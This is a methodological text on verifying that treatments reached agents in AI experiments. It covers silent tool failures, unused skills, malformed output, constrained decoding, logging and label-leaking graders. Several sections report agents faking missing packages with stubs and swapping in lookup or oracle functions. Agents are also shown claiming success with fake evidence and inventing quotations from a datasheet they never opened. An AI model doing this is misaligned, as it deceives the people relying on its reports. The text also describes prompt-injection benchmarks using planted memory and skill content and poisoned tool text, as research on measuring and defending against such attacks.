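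When a time limit is the treatment, it may affect only some runs. Wang and Huang tried to test one on a task whose repetitions took between 1.6 and 7.7 minutes. A limit that stopped the slow runs would not have affected the fast ones, so they did not report an estimate of its effect.

Error handling can hide failures by design. A programmer may write a tool that catches any error and continues with a default value, so that one bad file does not stop a long job. If the tool cannot open the log file and returns 0 failed log-ins, its output is the same as for a server that nobody attacked. The software that serves the model can hide failures too. On one of Jain's cloud machines, a missing compiler prevented this software from building its optimised routines, so it used others without reporting the change. An experiment there on the effect of the optimised routines would not have used them.

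A call may also succeed but return only part of the data. Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, audited ToolUniverse, a collection of scientific tools for agents. They reviewed 198 test cases for 15 databases and other resources by hand and confirmed 91 failures. Most arose in the databases' own programming interfaces (52) or in the code that connects those interfaces to the agent (25). Missing data or fields were the most common fault. The agent generally mentioned obvious errors, such as a refused log-in, but often did not mention that results might have been cut off. Singh and colleagues built their test cases around suspected faults, so their results cannot be used to estimate how often failures occur in ordinary use.

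Finally, a run may stop before the agent does anything. In one of Jain's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 either wrote code itself or delegated the work to a smaller local model, with 45 sessions in each arm. A subscription limit stopped 16 sessions before any model call, and Jain replaced them. With the replacements, direct coding passed 45 of 45 sessions and delegation passed 12 of 45. If the stopped sessions are counted as failures instead, the totals fall to 37 and 8. Replacing them is reasonable because the limit was unrelated to the quality of either method. Readers can compare the two sets of figures to judge how much the replacements matter, and direct coding passed far more sessions in both.

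### Scores of zero

Wang and Huang compared Mingbird with three existing harnesses, goose, opencode and agent-mini. Each harness ran 18 tasks with four models of roughly 2, 4, 12 and 35 billion parameters, for 72 runs per harness and 288 in total. A program scored the files each run left behind. Wang and Huang then went through the records of every run to find out what had happened.

| | Mingbird | goose | opencode | agent-mini |
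|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score (maximum 1) | 0.886 | 0.631 | 0.479 | 0.405 |
| Runs that never invoked a tool | 0 | 0 of 71 | 21 | 0 |
| Runs that lost the connection to the model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Runs that crashed | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Runs that reached the time limit | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Runs below half credit without a crash | 4 | 23 | 32 | 44 |

A scorer that looks only at files gives zero both to a run that never started and to an agent that worked for an hour and got everything wrong. The second zero is evidence about the agent's ability, but the first may not be. Even for the 21 opencode runs without a tool call, the cause is uncertain. Wang and Huang suspect that opencode treats some starting conditions as a finished task, but they did not examine its code, so the models could also be the cause.

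The software for agent-mini recorded its eight lost connections as completed runs. The experiment's rules allowed agent-mini up to 20 retries after an infrastructure failure, but these failures presumably didn't trigger any because they were logged as completions.

Run time can help show whether an agent that scored zero attempted the task. With the smallest model, the three older harnesses scored zero in 31 of 54 runs, and 53 of the 54 stopped within two minutes, although each was allowed at least 90. Wang and Huang conclude that most of these tasks were never seriously attempted. But their figures imply that at least 22 of the runs that stopped within two minutes earned some credit, so a short run doesn't prove that the agent did nothing. The evidence is clearer for agent-mini with the largest model, where 14 of 18 runs scored zero and the median run lasted 27 seconds, compared with 438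 to 890 seconds for the other harnesses. Wang and Huang treat those runs as a failed integration and draw no conclusion from them about the harness's quality.

Studies differ in how many zero scores come from real attempts. *Exploring the Agentic Frontier of Verilog Code Generation* (2026) tested agents that write descriptions of electronic circuits. Some models completed only 61% to 73% of their runs, but every model's most common failure was a run that finished normally with a wrong circuit.

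### Components that the agent replaced

An agent can also get a passing score when the treatment never ran, because it may write a substitute for a broken component. For *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, a student report from Uppsala University, Matter (2026) built four small software projects that each needed a package the agents had no legitimate way to obtain. The tests could pass only if an agent faked the package or changed the tests.

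In the first trials, the agent systems Repo2Run and SetupX tried to install the package, failed, and usually wrote a *stub*, a stand-in with the same name but without the real functions. Both systems mostly reported success. Repo2Run's check only confirmed that the testing software could find the tests, without running them. In later trials, SetupX faked the package in all 16 runs where the prompt had no rule against it, and in 15 of the 24 runs where it did. A simpler agent that Matter built had a direct rule and a clear way to stop and report the problem, and faked nothing in 16 runs. This suggests that agents fabricate partly because the harness gives them no acceptable way to fail.

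If the package being tested is missing and a stub takes its place, the results from that treatment arm are invalid. For example, in an experiment on whether a specialised mathematics library helps an agent, a stub would let the import succeed and the program finish, so the log would show an execution even though the library was missing.

*Beyond Execution* (2026) reports the same behaviour in agents that reproduce machine-learning research. When a component meant to learn or generate something failed, agents sometimes replaced it with a lookup function, which returns stored answers, or an oracle function, which has access to the correct ones. For example, if training a classifier fails, a function that looks up each label will still produce excellent accuracy. The paper introduces an auditing system, ABE-Ralph, that lists the components a method requires and checks the agent's code against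 the list. Over 30 reproduction runs in 12 areas of machine learning, the system reached a "robust execution rate" of 93% and identified five kinds of scientific failure, so running code did not guarantee a faithful experiment.

The agent's own account of a run is weak evidence that a component worked. *Failure as a Process* (2026), which examined command-line coding agents, found that agents claimed success with fake evidence in 26% of failed runs. In Yang and colleagues' benchmark, agents reported 665 of 949 failed runs as completed. Some of those agents may have had no way of knowing that the run had failed, because an altered command can return a normal-looking result.

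### Tools and documents that the agent never opened

An agent may not use a tool even when every component works. Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* (2026) reports the most widely quoted rate of non-use. Vercel, which makes the Next.js web framework, wanted coding agents to consult documentation for features too new to be in their training data. It either offered the documentation as a skill, which an agent has to choose to load, or put an index of it in AGENTS.md, a file that is always in the agent's context.

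| Documentation | Agent invoked the skill | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | no skill available | 53% |
| Skill | in 44% of cases | 53% |
| Skill, with an instruction to use it | in at least 95% of cases | 79% |
| Index in AGENTS.md | no skill needed | 100% |

The agent never invoked the skill in 56% of cases, so the second row does not show that the documentation was useless. But non-use does not fully explain why the average didn't rise. If the documentation had helped in the other 44%, the average should have risen, unless the skill did harm elsewhere or the sample was too small to show the gain. Vercel does not report the number of tasks, but its published pass rates are all consistent with a suite of 19, after rounding. In a suite of that size, the rise from 53% to 79% would mean five more tasks passed.

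The 26-point rise also combines the effects of two changes, because the instruction told the agent to explore the project first and then to invoke the skill. Vercel found that the order mattered, since an agent told that it "must" invoke the skill wrote one file correctly but missed a required change in another. The index in AGENTS.md also came with an instruction, which was to prefer the documentation over remembered knowledge. The index listed where the documents were, so the agent still had to open them, and Vercel does not report how often it did. mcp.directory's *CLAUDE.md vs AGENTS.md vs Skills* notes that other evaluations from early 2026 conflict, so it remains unclear which format works better. The 56% figure still shows that an available document may go unread in most runs.

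Wang and Huang checked the transcripts of all 72 Mingbird runs and found that none used its memory, its skills or its tool for dispatching batches of work. The average score of 0.886 is therefore not evidence about whether those features help.

In a separate set of trials, Wang and Huang switched individual features on and off, and rightly did not interpret the scores if a feature never activated. One feature hands parts of a task to sub-agents, but only when the main agent's plan has at least four unfinished items, two of them suitable for handing over. The small model wrote shorter, more general plans, and the feature never activated in six runs. The mean score was nevertheless 0.69 with the feature off and 0.29 with it on, and the 95% confidence interval for the drop excluded zero. Without a record of activations, the feature would have looked harmful. Wang and Huang did not change the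 prompt to force longer plans, because that would have altered what they were testing.

The treatment can also be in a document. Matter put the rule against faking packages in a project file called CONTRIBUTING.md instead of the prompt. Agents faked the package in 21 of 24 runs, compared with all 24 when the file contained neutral text. Many agents never opened the file, so the small difference reflects both how often agents read the rule and how often they followed it. By contrast, when the rule was in the prompt, it was in the agent's context at every step.

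In a delegation experiment, the main agent can do the work itself. Jain credited the smaller model's code in 11 of the 12 delegated sessions that passed. When agents don't use a treatment, the difference between arms usually shrinks towards zero, but here non-use could have made delegation look more successful than it was.

### Spurious failures

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, proposed an early way to handle both breakage and non-use in its March 2024 example guidelines. METR calls a failure "spurious" if it has little to do with the model's underlying ability and evaluators can easily fix it in a way that works across tasks. Crashes, broken tools and prompts that accidentally cut off the task instructions are always spurious. A "real" failure, such as faulty reasoning about a technical concept, has no obvious fix. A third group, "tradeoffs", covers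 failures where a fix would help on some tasks and hurt on others.

The guidelines class non-use as a spurious failure when an agent keeps to a few tools even if they suit the task badly, and as a tradeoff when it uses a tool in one place but forgets it in another. The difference is whether one general fix, such as a line in the prompt, would work everywhere. Vercel's experience with the wording of its instruction suggests that this can be hard to judge in advance.

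METR asked evaluators to read every test run that fell short of the best score and write down why the agent had failed. If the failure was spurious, they could repair it and rerun the task, patch it and continue, or count the run as a success. METR warned that evaluators who wrongly label real failures as spurious will overestimate a model's abilities. It described its recommendations as informed guesses and had not confirmed by experiment that the three groups were distinct.

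METR wanted to estimate the most that a model could do with moderate further development, so counting generously was the cautious choice. Generous counting would distort a comparison between arms, however. Counting a run with a broken Python tool as a success would credit Python with a solution it didn't produce, and rerunning only the treated arm's crashes would give that arm extra attempts.

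## Malformed structured output

An agent can pick the right tool and still get no result because the software around it cannot read the request. Agents write their tool calls as *structured output*, text that has to fit a machine-readable format, and one missing bracket can make a call unreadable. Some software reports the error, but other software repairs the text or substitutes a default value, so the log may show a call, or a decision not to call, that the model never wrote.

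### From text to action

Before an agent can call a tool, the harness or the provider's software has to write the tool's name, description and parameters into the prompt, using a template that differs between model families. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) studies agents that fail without an error message. It used one model, Gemma-2-27B, whose template ignores the list of tools. Naagarajan and Streif had to put the descriptions into the first user message, because otherwise the model would have received no information about its tools.

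The model writes a tool call as text, typically an opening marker, a JSON object (named fields inside braces) and a closing marker. A *parser*, a program that turns text into data, looks for the opening marker, reads the fields and passes them to the harness, which runs the tool. If the parser finds no opening marker, the harness runs nothing.

Suppose the agent that counts failed log-ins wants to run its script with a time limit of 600 seconds. A valid call could look like this:

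```
{"tool": "run_python", "arguments": {"file": "count_logins.py", "timeout": 600}}
```

If the reply reaches its maximum length just before the end, the call breaks off:

```
{"tool": "run_python", "arguments": {"file": "count_logins.py", "timeout": 60
```

| Parser | What it does with the broken call | What happens in the run |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | Rejects it because the closing braces are missing | The harness reports an error, and the agent may try again |
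| Repairing | Adds two closing braces | The script runs with a limit of 60 seconds instead of 600 |
| With defaults | Substitutes a preset value, here "no tool call" | The run continues as if the agent had chosen not to use the tool |

The strict parser discards the call but records an error that evaluators can count. Repair often restores the intended call, but here it produces a valid call with a time limit that nobody chose, so the script may stop partway through the log files. The parser with defaults does the most damage to a compliance check, because it records a formatting error as a decision by the agent.

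*Toward Agentic Governance* (Zhang, Chu and Krishnan, 2026) studies when agents reply to a challenge on a public forum and when they decline, using a parser that repairs malformed output. For open models, the parser first tries to read the output as JSON. If that fails, it adds missing closing braces, then searches for telltale phrases, treating "thanks for" as a sign of a substantive reply. It recovers about 40% of the outputs that a plain JSON parser rejects and marks the rest as errors. Phrase matching is crude, and in a spot check of ten replies by Llama 3.1 8B that the parser had classed as substantive, five were refusals with an explanation.

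In the same study, Zhang and colleagues sent too many requests at once through Claude's command-line tool, and the service returned rate-limit errors. An early version of their parser labelled these errors "no response" by default, which was also the valid label for an agent that had declined to reply. In two communities, about 82% of the results were errors, so the labels alone would have suggested that the agent ignored most challenges. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the runs with one or two requests at a time, the error rate fell below 2%.

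Parsers can also misread valid calls. Naagarajan and Streif's agents could write tool calls in two formats, Llama's own JSON format and one that begins with a function tag. The first version of their parser recognised only the function tag and labelled every tool call as a "user response", although the tools had run and the simulated environment had logged their results. A compliance check based on the parser's labels would have found no tool calls and wrongly voided a working arm. Naagarajan and Streif replaced the parser with one that counts opening and closing braces to find where each JSON object ends, then parsed every run again and checked 654 tool results against the environment's logs.

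### Constrained decoding

Developers can prevent most malformed output with *constrained decoding*, which forces output into a format by forbidding every token that would break it. At each step, a model assigns a probability *p*(*t*) to every token *t* that could come next. The decoding software works out which tokens the format allows at that point and adds up their probabilities to get a total, *Z*. It then replaces the model's probabilities with new ones:

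*q*(*t*) = *p*(*t*) / *Z* if the format allows *t*

*q*(*t*) = 0 if the format forbids *t*

Dividing by *Z* makes the remaining probabilities add up to 1 again. In practice, the software sets the score of each forbidden token to minus infinity before converting scores into probabilities (Li, Zhang and Lv, 2026, *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs*). Engineers call this a *token mask*.

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.90 to the marker that opens a tool call, 0.06 to an opening brace and 0.04 to everything else. If the format allows only an opening brace, *Z*, the total probability of the allowed tokens, is 0.06, and the brace's new probability is 0.06 / 0.06 = 1. The model was very likely to call a tool, but the output doesn't show this.

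Constrained decoding can also change which valid output the model produces, because the mask works on one token at a time. For example, suppose a model is equally likely to begin with A or B, and the format allows both. Without constraints, it would continue in a valid way 1% of the time after A and 99% of the time after B. Letting the model write freely and discarding the invalid outputs would leave a set in which 1% begin with A, compared with half under constrained decoding.

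Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, measured how such a constraint affects small models that act as routers, which pick a tool for a user's request or decline if none fits. Lee tested three Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on 200 requests that needed a tool and 200 that did not, in English and Korean. The prompt was the same in all three conditions. In the first, the model could write up to 256 tokens. In the second, the software stopped it at the end of the first line. In the third, the software also limited the answer to ten tool names or "None".

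Lee included the middle condition because a format constraint also determines where the output ends. With the smallest model in Korean, the two changes had opposite effects on how often the model correctly declined:

| Condition | Correctly declined |
|---|---|
| Free answer | 64.0% |
| Stopped after one line | 44.0% |
| Stopped after one line and limited to the allowed answers | 63.5% |

Comparing only the free and fully constrained conditions would have shown a difference of half a point, suggesting that the constraint had almost no effect. In English, limiting the same model's one-line answers to the allowed names reduced correct refusals from 59.0% to 35.5%, while correct tool choices rose from 16.5% to 43.0%. Compared with free answers, the full constraint clearly reduced correct refusals in four of the six combinations of model and language, by up to 29.5 points, and clearly increased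 them in none.

These losses are much larger than those in an earlier study by a different Lee and colleagues, which Lee summarises. There, asking for JSON lowered scores by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it lowered them by another 1.6. But that study left out tool calls, where a constraint can remove some of the available actions as well as change how the model writes them.

### A datasheet agent that never opened the datasheet

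Engineers at the chip maker Infineon use an agent to extract values from datasheets, which are manufacturers' specifications for electronic components. Ye and Lin (2026) tested models for this service in *Fidelity Is Not Enough*. The agent had tools for loading a datasheet, searching it and reading its tables. A grader checked *fidelity*, meaning whether each extracted value matched the datasheet. Qwen, an open model, passed this check on every claim without calling any tools.

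The cause was a setting called `output_format`, which Ye and Lin had used to attach a *schema* (a description of the required fields) to each request so that the final answer would be well formed. With Anthropic's models, the schema applied only to the last turn, and the agent could use its tools before then. The software that served Qwen turned the setting into a token mask that applied from the first token of every reply. The mask blocked the token that opens a tool call, so Qwen could only fill in the schema's fields. It supplied correct values along with invented quotations from a document it had never opened.

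The grader could not catch this because it checked only the value. Someone noticed the problem while reading a log of the tool calls, and Ye and Lin later built an automatic detector for such runs. The correct values may have come from the model's training data, since the datasheets are public, or from the prompt, which a later code review found had been leaking the graded answers. Most of the benchmark's design dates from before Ye and Lin fixed the leak.

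To fix the tool calls, Ye and Lin removed the setting and gave the agent a tool for submitting its answer. The required fields became the tool's arguments, so the answer still had a fixed format, but the agent could call other tools first. Qwen then used the datasheet tools about as much as the other models did.

Li and colleagues found the same fault in a production system, where an agent stopped calling tools even for tasks that clearly needed outside information, though its answers still fitted the schema. When they removed the schema and changed nothing else, the agent called tools again. They reproduced the fault with several open models and traced it to a token mask. They solved it by running the agent in two passes, one for using tools without a schema and another for writing the answer with one.

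Li and colleagues also hypothesize that models may prioritize the schema over taking action. The mask already explains the missing calls, because it makes them impossible. Researchers could test the hypothesis by measuring the probability that the model assigns to the opening marker before the mask applies. If it stays high, the model would still have been likely to call the tool without the mask.

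Enforcing an output schema could void an experiment by blocking tool calls. Suppose a team offers a search tool in only one arm but requires JSON answers in both. If the decoder enforces the schema by masking every token that doesn't fit it, the model can't call the tool, so neither arm can search. Both arms still return valid JSON, and the team concludes that search does not help.

### A pilot with no scorable trials

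A request to a provider can succeed and still return unusable output. Bronder (2026), in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, tested whether Claude Opus 5 repeats an unsupported claim. In each trial, the model had to give an item's colour code or abstain, and some trials contained a false code. In an early pilot of 24 trials, the model also had a tool for checking the code. All 24 requests returned HTTP status 200, which means success, but Bronder could not score any of the trials. In 23 trials the tool call was malformed, and in the other the reported stop reason did not match the expected one.

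Counting these trials as resistance would have been a mistake, as with the uninterpretable outputs in Ahmed and Abbas's experiment. In the main studies, Bronder allowed one attempt per trial and never counted an unscorable trial as an abstention or as a rejection of the false code.

Bronder later recovered the 23 trials by sending a follow-up request for each. The model used the checking tool in all of them and never adopted a false code. Bronder lists these trials as a recovery rather than an independent run and excludes them from the main results. In a larger run two days after the pilot, the model called a checking tool successfully in all 144 trials, so the pilot's set-up probably caused the malformed calls.

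### Unequal malformation between arms

Malformed output reduces the score of both arms, but it biases the comparison only if the arms differ in how often or on which tasks it occurs. Suppose an agent works out the right answer in 60% of runs in both arms. Its output is malformed in 5% of control runs and 20% of treated runs, regardless of whether the answer is right, and the grader counts malformed output as wrong. The scores are then:

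Control: 0.95 × 60% = 57%

Treated: 0.80 × 60% = 48%

The treatment appears to lower the score by 9 points even though it has no effect on problem solving. A larger experiment would only make this difference look more certain. The treated agent would have to solve 71% of its tasks (57 / 0.80) to match the control agent's score.

Zhang and colleagues' data show that a small change in the prompt can produce gaps of this size. In one experiment, they gave the open model gpt-oss-20B the same kind of forum exchange under ten community names, with 200 outputs per name. The share of outputs that even their repairing parser could not read ranged from 13.5% for a forum about building computers to 42% for one about passing thoughts. They excluded unreadable outputs from their rates, so the results for the two forums are based on different fractions of the runs.

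Larger changes can have the same effect. Ye and Lin found that after an update to the software that served Qwen, the model could still call tools with small schemas, but with a large one it repeated a tool-call token until it reached the output limit. If a team had compared a simple tool with a detailed one on that service, most of the malformed output would have been in the detailed tool's arm.

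Retrying until the output is valid can bias the comparison because it favours answers that are easy to format. Suppose that in both arms an agent writes a long program in half of its runs and a short one in the other half. Long programs solve the task 80% of the time and short ones 40%, so the agent's true success rate is 60% in each arm. Short programs are never malformed, but long ones are malformed 10% of the time in the control arm and 40% in the treated arm.

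| Arm | Malformed runs | Score if malformed counts as wrong | Score after retrying until valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 5% | 56% | 59% |
| Treated | 20% | 44% | 55% |

Each retry gives the agent another chance to write a short program, which always passes the parser but solves fewer tasks. In the treated arm, 37.5% of the accepted programs are long, compared with 50% of the programs the agent first wrote. Retrying reduces the false gap from 12 points to 4. Dropping the malformed runs would give the same scores in this example.

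Bias in the other direction is also possible. If malformed answers are mostly wrong, retries give the agent extra attempts at tasks it was failing, and the arm with more malformed output gets more of these attempts. An error message sent with the retry may also help the agent by making it recheck its answer. But retries use time and tokens, which hurts the agent if its budget is fixed. If the finished product will retry malformed calls, the experiment should too, with the same limit in both arms. The harness should keep the first attempts so that the original rate of malformed output remains visible.

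### Whether the model or the harness is at fault

The best argument for counting malformed output against the model is that following a format is part of the job. Someone who asks an agent for a calendar file can't use one that their calendar won't open, however good the agent's reasoning was. In *STAGE-Claw*, Liang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 40 personal-assistant tasks and found an invalid format in 75.0% of the runs that did not pass. This category covered faulty JSON, missing fields and wrong file names. A run could have several kinds of fault, so the format did not necessarily cause all of these failures. But when a task asks for a particular file, producing the wrong one should count as the agent's failure rather than the harness's.

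Lee's results also suggest that malformed output does not usually contain a good answer. Constrained decoding turned 698 wrong responses into correct refusals. The earlier output had contained no readable answer in 545 of those cases, and the scorer had not rejected a correct decision in any of them, so a more lenient scorer would not have recovered any correct answers.

Malformed output can be blamed on the harness because a format is only a convention between a model and the software around it, and a mismatch can give a capable model a score of zero. Ye and Lin's results for two models, for example, don't measure whether the models can read a datasheet. Their harness expected replies in Anthropic's style and could not classify those of Llama-3.3-70B as either tool calls or final answers, so the agent looped until its budget ran out. For DeepSeek-R1-70B, the serving software did not provide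 the markers that its own parser required, so it rejected every request.

Even when a run clearly fails because of the model's output, the cause may lie outside the model. Qwen3.6-27B passed 23, 19 and 15 of 25 claims in three repetitions with its reasoning mode on, and 25, 24 and 24 with it off. Many of the failed runs with reasoning on ended without a submitted answer. Ye and Lin attribute the difference to a known problem between the reasoning mode and the serving software.

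Counting malformed output against the model makes sense when the goal is to measure how often a model will finish the job in a particular harness. Liang and colleagues accept that their scores may partly reflect the harness and its tools. This matters little to a company choosing a complete product, because its users would meet the same failures. When the goal is to learn whether the model can solve the problem, or whether a treatment helps it do so, a mismatch with the parser is noise, which the team should fix or at least measure separately. Under METR's guidelines, it would count as a spurious failure.

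Researchers can measure a parser's effect by running the same raw outputs through a different one. Zhang and colleagues did this with Claude's replies, because they had used different parsers for Claude and for the open models. They compared how often the agent declined to answer visible and hidden challenges. For the command-line version, the new parser changed 43 of 600 labels, but the difference between the two conditions stayed at 31.3 points because the changes were spread almost evenly. For direct requests to the model, the difference fell from 5.1 to 5.0 points. The test covered only Claude, whose output was mostly well formed, so it doesn't show how a strict parser would have affected the results for the open models.

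No parser could have found a call in Qwen's repeated tokens. To tell whether the model or the serving software was responsible, researchers would have to run the same model on different serving software. Ye and Lin blame the serving software because the same model had worked before the update and still handled small schemas after it.

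## Recording and checking that the treatment ran

In the hypothetical Python experiment, the team had counts for only three of the eight events between assignment and use. A fuller log would supply most of the missing counts. It has to record what the software sent and received, because the request to the model can be wrong even when the arm's label and configuration file are correct.

### What to log in each run

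| Record | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Arm and settings at the start | Assignment and configuration | Whether the settings affected any request |
| Exact text of every request | What left the harness | What the provider's software did with it |
| Hash of the treatment's text, taken from the request | Delivery of the right version to the right arm | Whether the model's template passed it on |
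| Model name in the response | Which model the provider reports | Whether the provider changed how it runs that model |
| The model's raw reply, before parsing | Whether the agent wrote a call | Whether the harness recognised it |
| Arguments that reached the program | Whether the call arrived unaltered | Whether the program finished |
| Exit status of every process | Whether a process reported an error | Whether the output is complete and correct |
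| Tool result as it stands in the next request | Return of the result to the model | Whether the agent relied on it |
| Start and end time of each step | Order of events, and steps that hit a time limit | Why a step was slow |

Hashes make it practical to check the delivered text in every run, because changing one letter changes the hash. The team could extract the tool's description from each outgoing request, hash it, and compare the result with the hash of the planned description. If the hashes matched in all 200 treated runs, the harness sent the description even in the 110 runs without a call, and the agent probably chose not to use the tool in those runs. If the description were missing from 80 of those 110, the team would have 80 configuration faults to repair.

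The hash has to be computed from the request itself, because a hash of the file containing the description only shows that the file hasn't changed. In long runs, the harness should repeat the comparison at every step, since truncation can remove text that was in the first request.

Even a complete log of requests doesn't include the final text that the model's template produces from them. Researchers who run a model on their own machines can save that text. With a hosted model, they can do a rough check using the number of input tokens that the provider reports. Adding a 300-token tool description, for example, should raise that number by about 300.

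Timing is especially important when the treatment is an event. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in office software whose contents change during a task. In one task, a clinic session moves after the agent has read its original location. If the session moved before the agent opened the page, the agent would never have had outdated information, and the run would not contain the treatment. The log therefore has separate entries for the application serving the old value, the record changing, and the harness passing the page to the model, though none of these entries shows that the model understood the page.

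### Why the agent's own account is not evidence

An agent's statement that it ran a script or read a file does not prove that it did, because the model can generate that statement either way. The Qwen agent that never opened its datasheet invented quotations to go with its values, so asking it for its source would have produced convincing false evidence.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessSafe*, require a record from the harness or evidence from outside it to show that a model read a file or that a tool succeeded, rather than accepting the model's claim. HarnessSafe is a benchmark of 328 cases in which planted content, for example in an agent's memory or in a skill, may influence a later task that looks harmless. Each attack run has a unique string, called a *canary*, and the researchers operate a *honeypot*, a decoy server that records whatever it receives. They place a run in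 the most serious category only if the exact canary reaches the honeypot during the later task. A canary in the model's answer is not enough, nor is one in the arguments of a tool call, since the call may have failed.

The researchers count a run as one in which the agent never encountered the planted content only if the logging was working and would have recorded the contact. If they cannot tell whether the agent had no contact or the log is incomplete, they treat the run as invalid.

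### Verifying delivery step by step

After finding that their attack texts had never reached the models, Ahmed and Abbas wrote down an algorithm for verifying delivery. It uses the 10,200 rows of results and the stored records of what each request contained.

1. Hash the task itself, meaning its text, the expected sequence of calls and the execution plan.
2. List the hashes of everything that went to the model with the task, including the tool descriptions, the general notice about the tools, the system prompt, the retrieved content and any defence.
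3. Add a hash of the complete request, the model's exact name and version, and the template that turned the messages into model input. Rows that match on all of these are repeats of one request.
4. Stop if any item is missing or malformed. If the text of the request survives, recompute its hash instead of relying on the stored one.
5. Compare the repeats of each request. Under greedy decoding, they should agree in every turn, action and verdict, so any difference signals a fault.
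6. Compare each delivered component with the planned version and record a separate verdict for it. For an attack text, the verdict states whether it was in the model's input. For a defence, it states whether the defence changed the input or the program's behaviour.
7. Check the totals, which here are 15 tasks, 45 combinations of task and tool text, and 180 requests.
8. Attach the arm labels, and check that each of the 60 matched sets contains all three versions of the tool text.

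The labels come last so that they cannot influence which requests count as different. If two arms have different labels but identical hashes, they are the same arm. The separate verdicts in step 6 allowed Ahmed and Abbas to keep the two treatments that had reached the models and void the others.

Most agent experiments don't use greedy decoding, so they would need a different version of step 5. Without greedy decoding, replies to the same request vary, and so do later requests, which contain those replies. Researchers can compare only the parts of each request that should stay fixed, such as the system prompt and the tool descriptions.

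The algorithm would also be useful before an experiment. The harness left the attack texts out of every run, so one trial run per arm would have revealed the empty fields.

Ahmed and Abbas's Integrity Chain has seven links, from the intended treatment to the unit of analysis, and delivery is only part of it. They name the minimum evidence for each link and stop the inference if a link fails. For example, to establish what an agent did, they require the harness's record of the calls it carried out. A call the model only proposed does not count.

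### A grader that used the assigned condition

Recording the assigned arm beside each run's behaviour creates a new risk, because the grader may use the label, as Ahmed and Abbas's original grader did. It received a flag, *A*, which was 1 if the tool text was poisoned and the run was not one of those meant to measure useful work, and 0 otherwise. Once a run had passed some basic checks, the grader chose a verdict as follows:

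| Flag | Behaviour | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| *A* = 0 | Any | Benign |
| *A* = 1 | Protected data reached a forbidden destination | Critical exploit |
| *A* = 1 | The agent used at least two tools, without such a transfer | Attack success |
| *A* = 1 | Anything else | Hijack attempt |

The software had counted the unauthorised calls in each run, but the rule for attack success ignored that count.

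The *treatment-invariance test* detects this kind of fault. Let *B* be the record of what the agent did, *T* the treatment label, and *f* the grader. For any two labels *T*₀ and *T*₁, the grader must satisfy

*f*(*B*, *T*₀) = *f*(*B*, *T*₁)

To run the test, researchers keep each run's behaviour fixed, substitute every other permitted label, and grade the run again. One changed verdict is enough to reject the grader. When Ahmed and Abbas switched off only the flag, 31 verdicts of attack success changed.

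The project's ordinary tests had missed the fault because one of them contained the same mistake. It supplied the flag and two tool uses and passed if the grader returned "attack success", which the grader did. No test had changed the label while keeping the behaviour the same.

Passing the treatment-invariance test shows only that the label has no direct effect on the verdict. Software might compute a value from the label at an earlier stage and store it as if it described behaviour. Ahmed and Abbas planted such a value, and their automated checker did not detect it. A grader that is blind to the treatment can also be wrong. Two reviewers who did not know the conditions agreed with each other on all 96 interpretable cases but disagreed with the corrected grader on four.

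A grader that checks for violations can fail the test for a legitimate reason when the treatment changes what the agent is allowed to do. For example, if the treatment is an instruction not to open a certain file, opening it is a violation only in the treated arm. The simplest solution is to grade whether the agent opened the file, which means the same thing in both arms.

### The datasheet detector

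Ye and Lin built a detector for runs like those in which Qwen gave correct values without reading the datasheet. It applies two rules to the tool-call logs of only those runs that gave a correct value. The first flags a run if the agent never navigated the datasheet. The second flags a run if the agent navigated the datasheet but used neither the text search nor the table reader, which it would need for a second look.

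To test the detector, Ye and Lin ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 twice on each of 25 claims, once without the navigation tools and once without the search and table tools. They then inserted a correct value into each answer, which gave them 50 planted faults. The detector flagged all 50, but this was guaranteed because the runs lacked exactly the tools that the rules check for.

The detector raised no flags on 207 clean runs. If the true rate of false alarms is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing none in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper limit for *p*, which is 1.4% for 207 runs. But many of the runs repeated the same claim with the same model, and Ye and Lin note that the runs cover only 74 combinations of claim and model, or 25 claims. Counting combinations instead of runs raises the upper limit to 4.0%, and counting claims raises it to about 11%.

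A low false-alarm rate is easy to achieve with rules this lenient. The clean runs averaged five search or table calls, and only 6 of the 207 made exactly one. An agent could do far less checking than usual without triggering the second rule.

Ye and Lin also tested a fault that their rules could not detect, because the rules check whether an agent called its tools and not what the tools returned. In 100 runs with Claude and GPT-5.1, the agents had all their tools, but the tools returned either nothing or text from the wrong datasheet. The agents answered in only 8 runs, always wrongly, and six of those answers accurately reported the contents of the wrong datasheet. Searching the correct datasheet for the source text the agent quoted would catch some of these faults. This check flagged all 11 wrong-datasheet runs in which the agent had stored a quotation.

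The detector's live use adds little evidence. The tool-call log covered 17 of the service's 126 jobs, only 14 of those 17 could have raised a flag, and none did. The live service also used some different rules.

### Checking the one field that differs

When two arms should differ in a single field, researchers can check that field in every run. Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Outcome Monitors*, tested software that warns an agent when a tool returns a suspicious result, such as a negative price, and lists other tools the agent could try. To find out whether the warning or the list was helping, they ran 57 workflows with two DeepSeek models in three arms. One arm had no warnings, and the other two attached a general warning to every tool result, one with the list and one without.

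| Workflows completed, of 57 | No warning | Warning without the list | Warning with the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 17 | 14 | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 12 | 16 | 24 |

Panthi and Abdelfattah checked all 1,216 warnings that agents received in the arm with the list and all 1,090 in the arm without it. They found the list's field in every warning in the first arm and none in the second. Across both models, adding the list raised completion by 11.4 percentage points (95% interval 2.6 to 20.2). The warning alone added 0.9 points (−6.1 to 7.9). Because the check confirmed that the text of the warnings differed as planned, the list is a credible explanation for the gain.

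The researchers had good reason to check. In an earlier experiment, the arm that received constant warnings had performed well, but an audit after the run found that these warnings also included the list. The result therefore could not separate the effect of constant warnings from the effect of the list.

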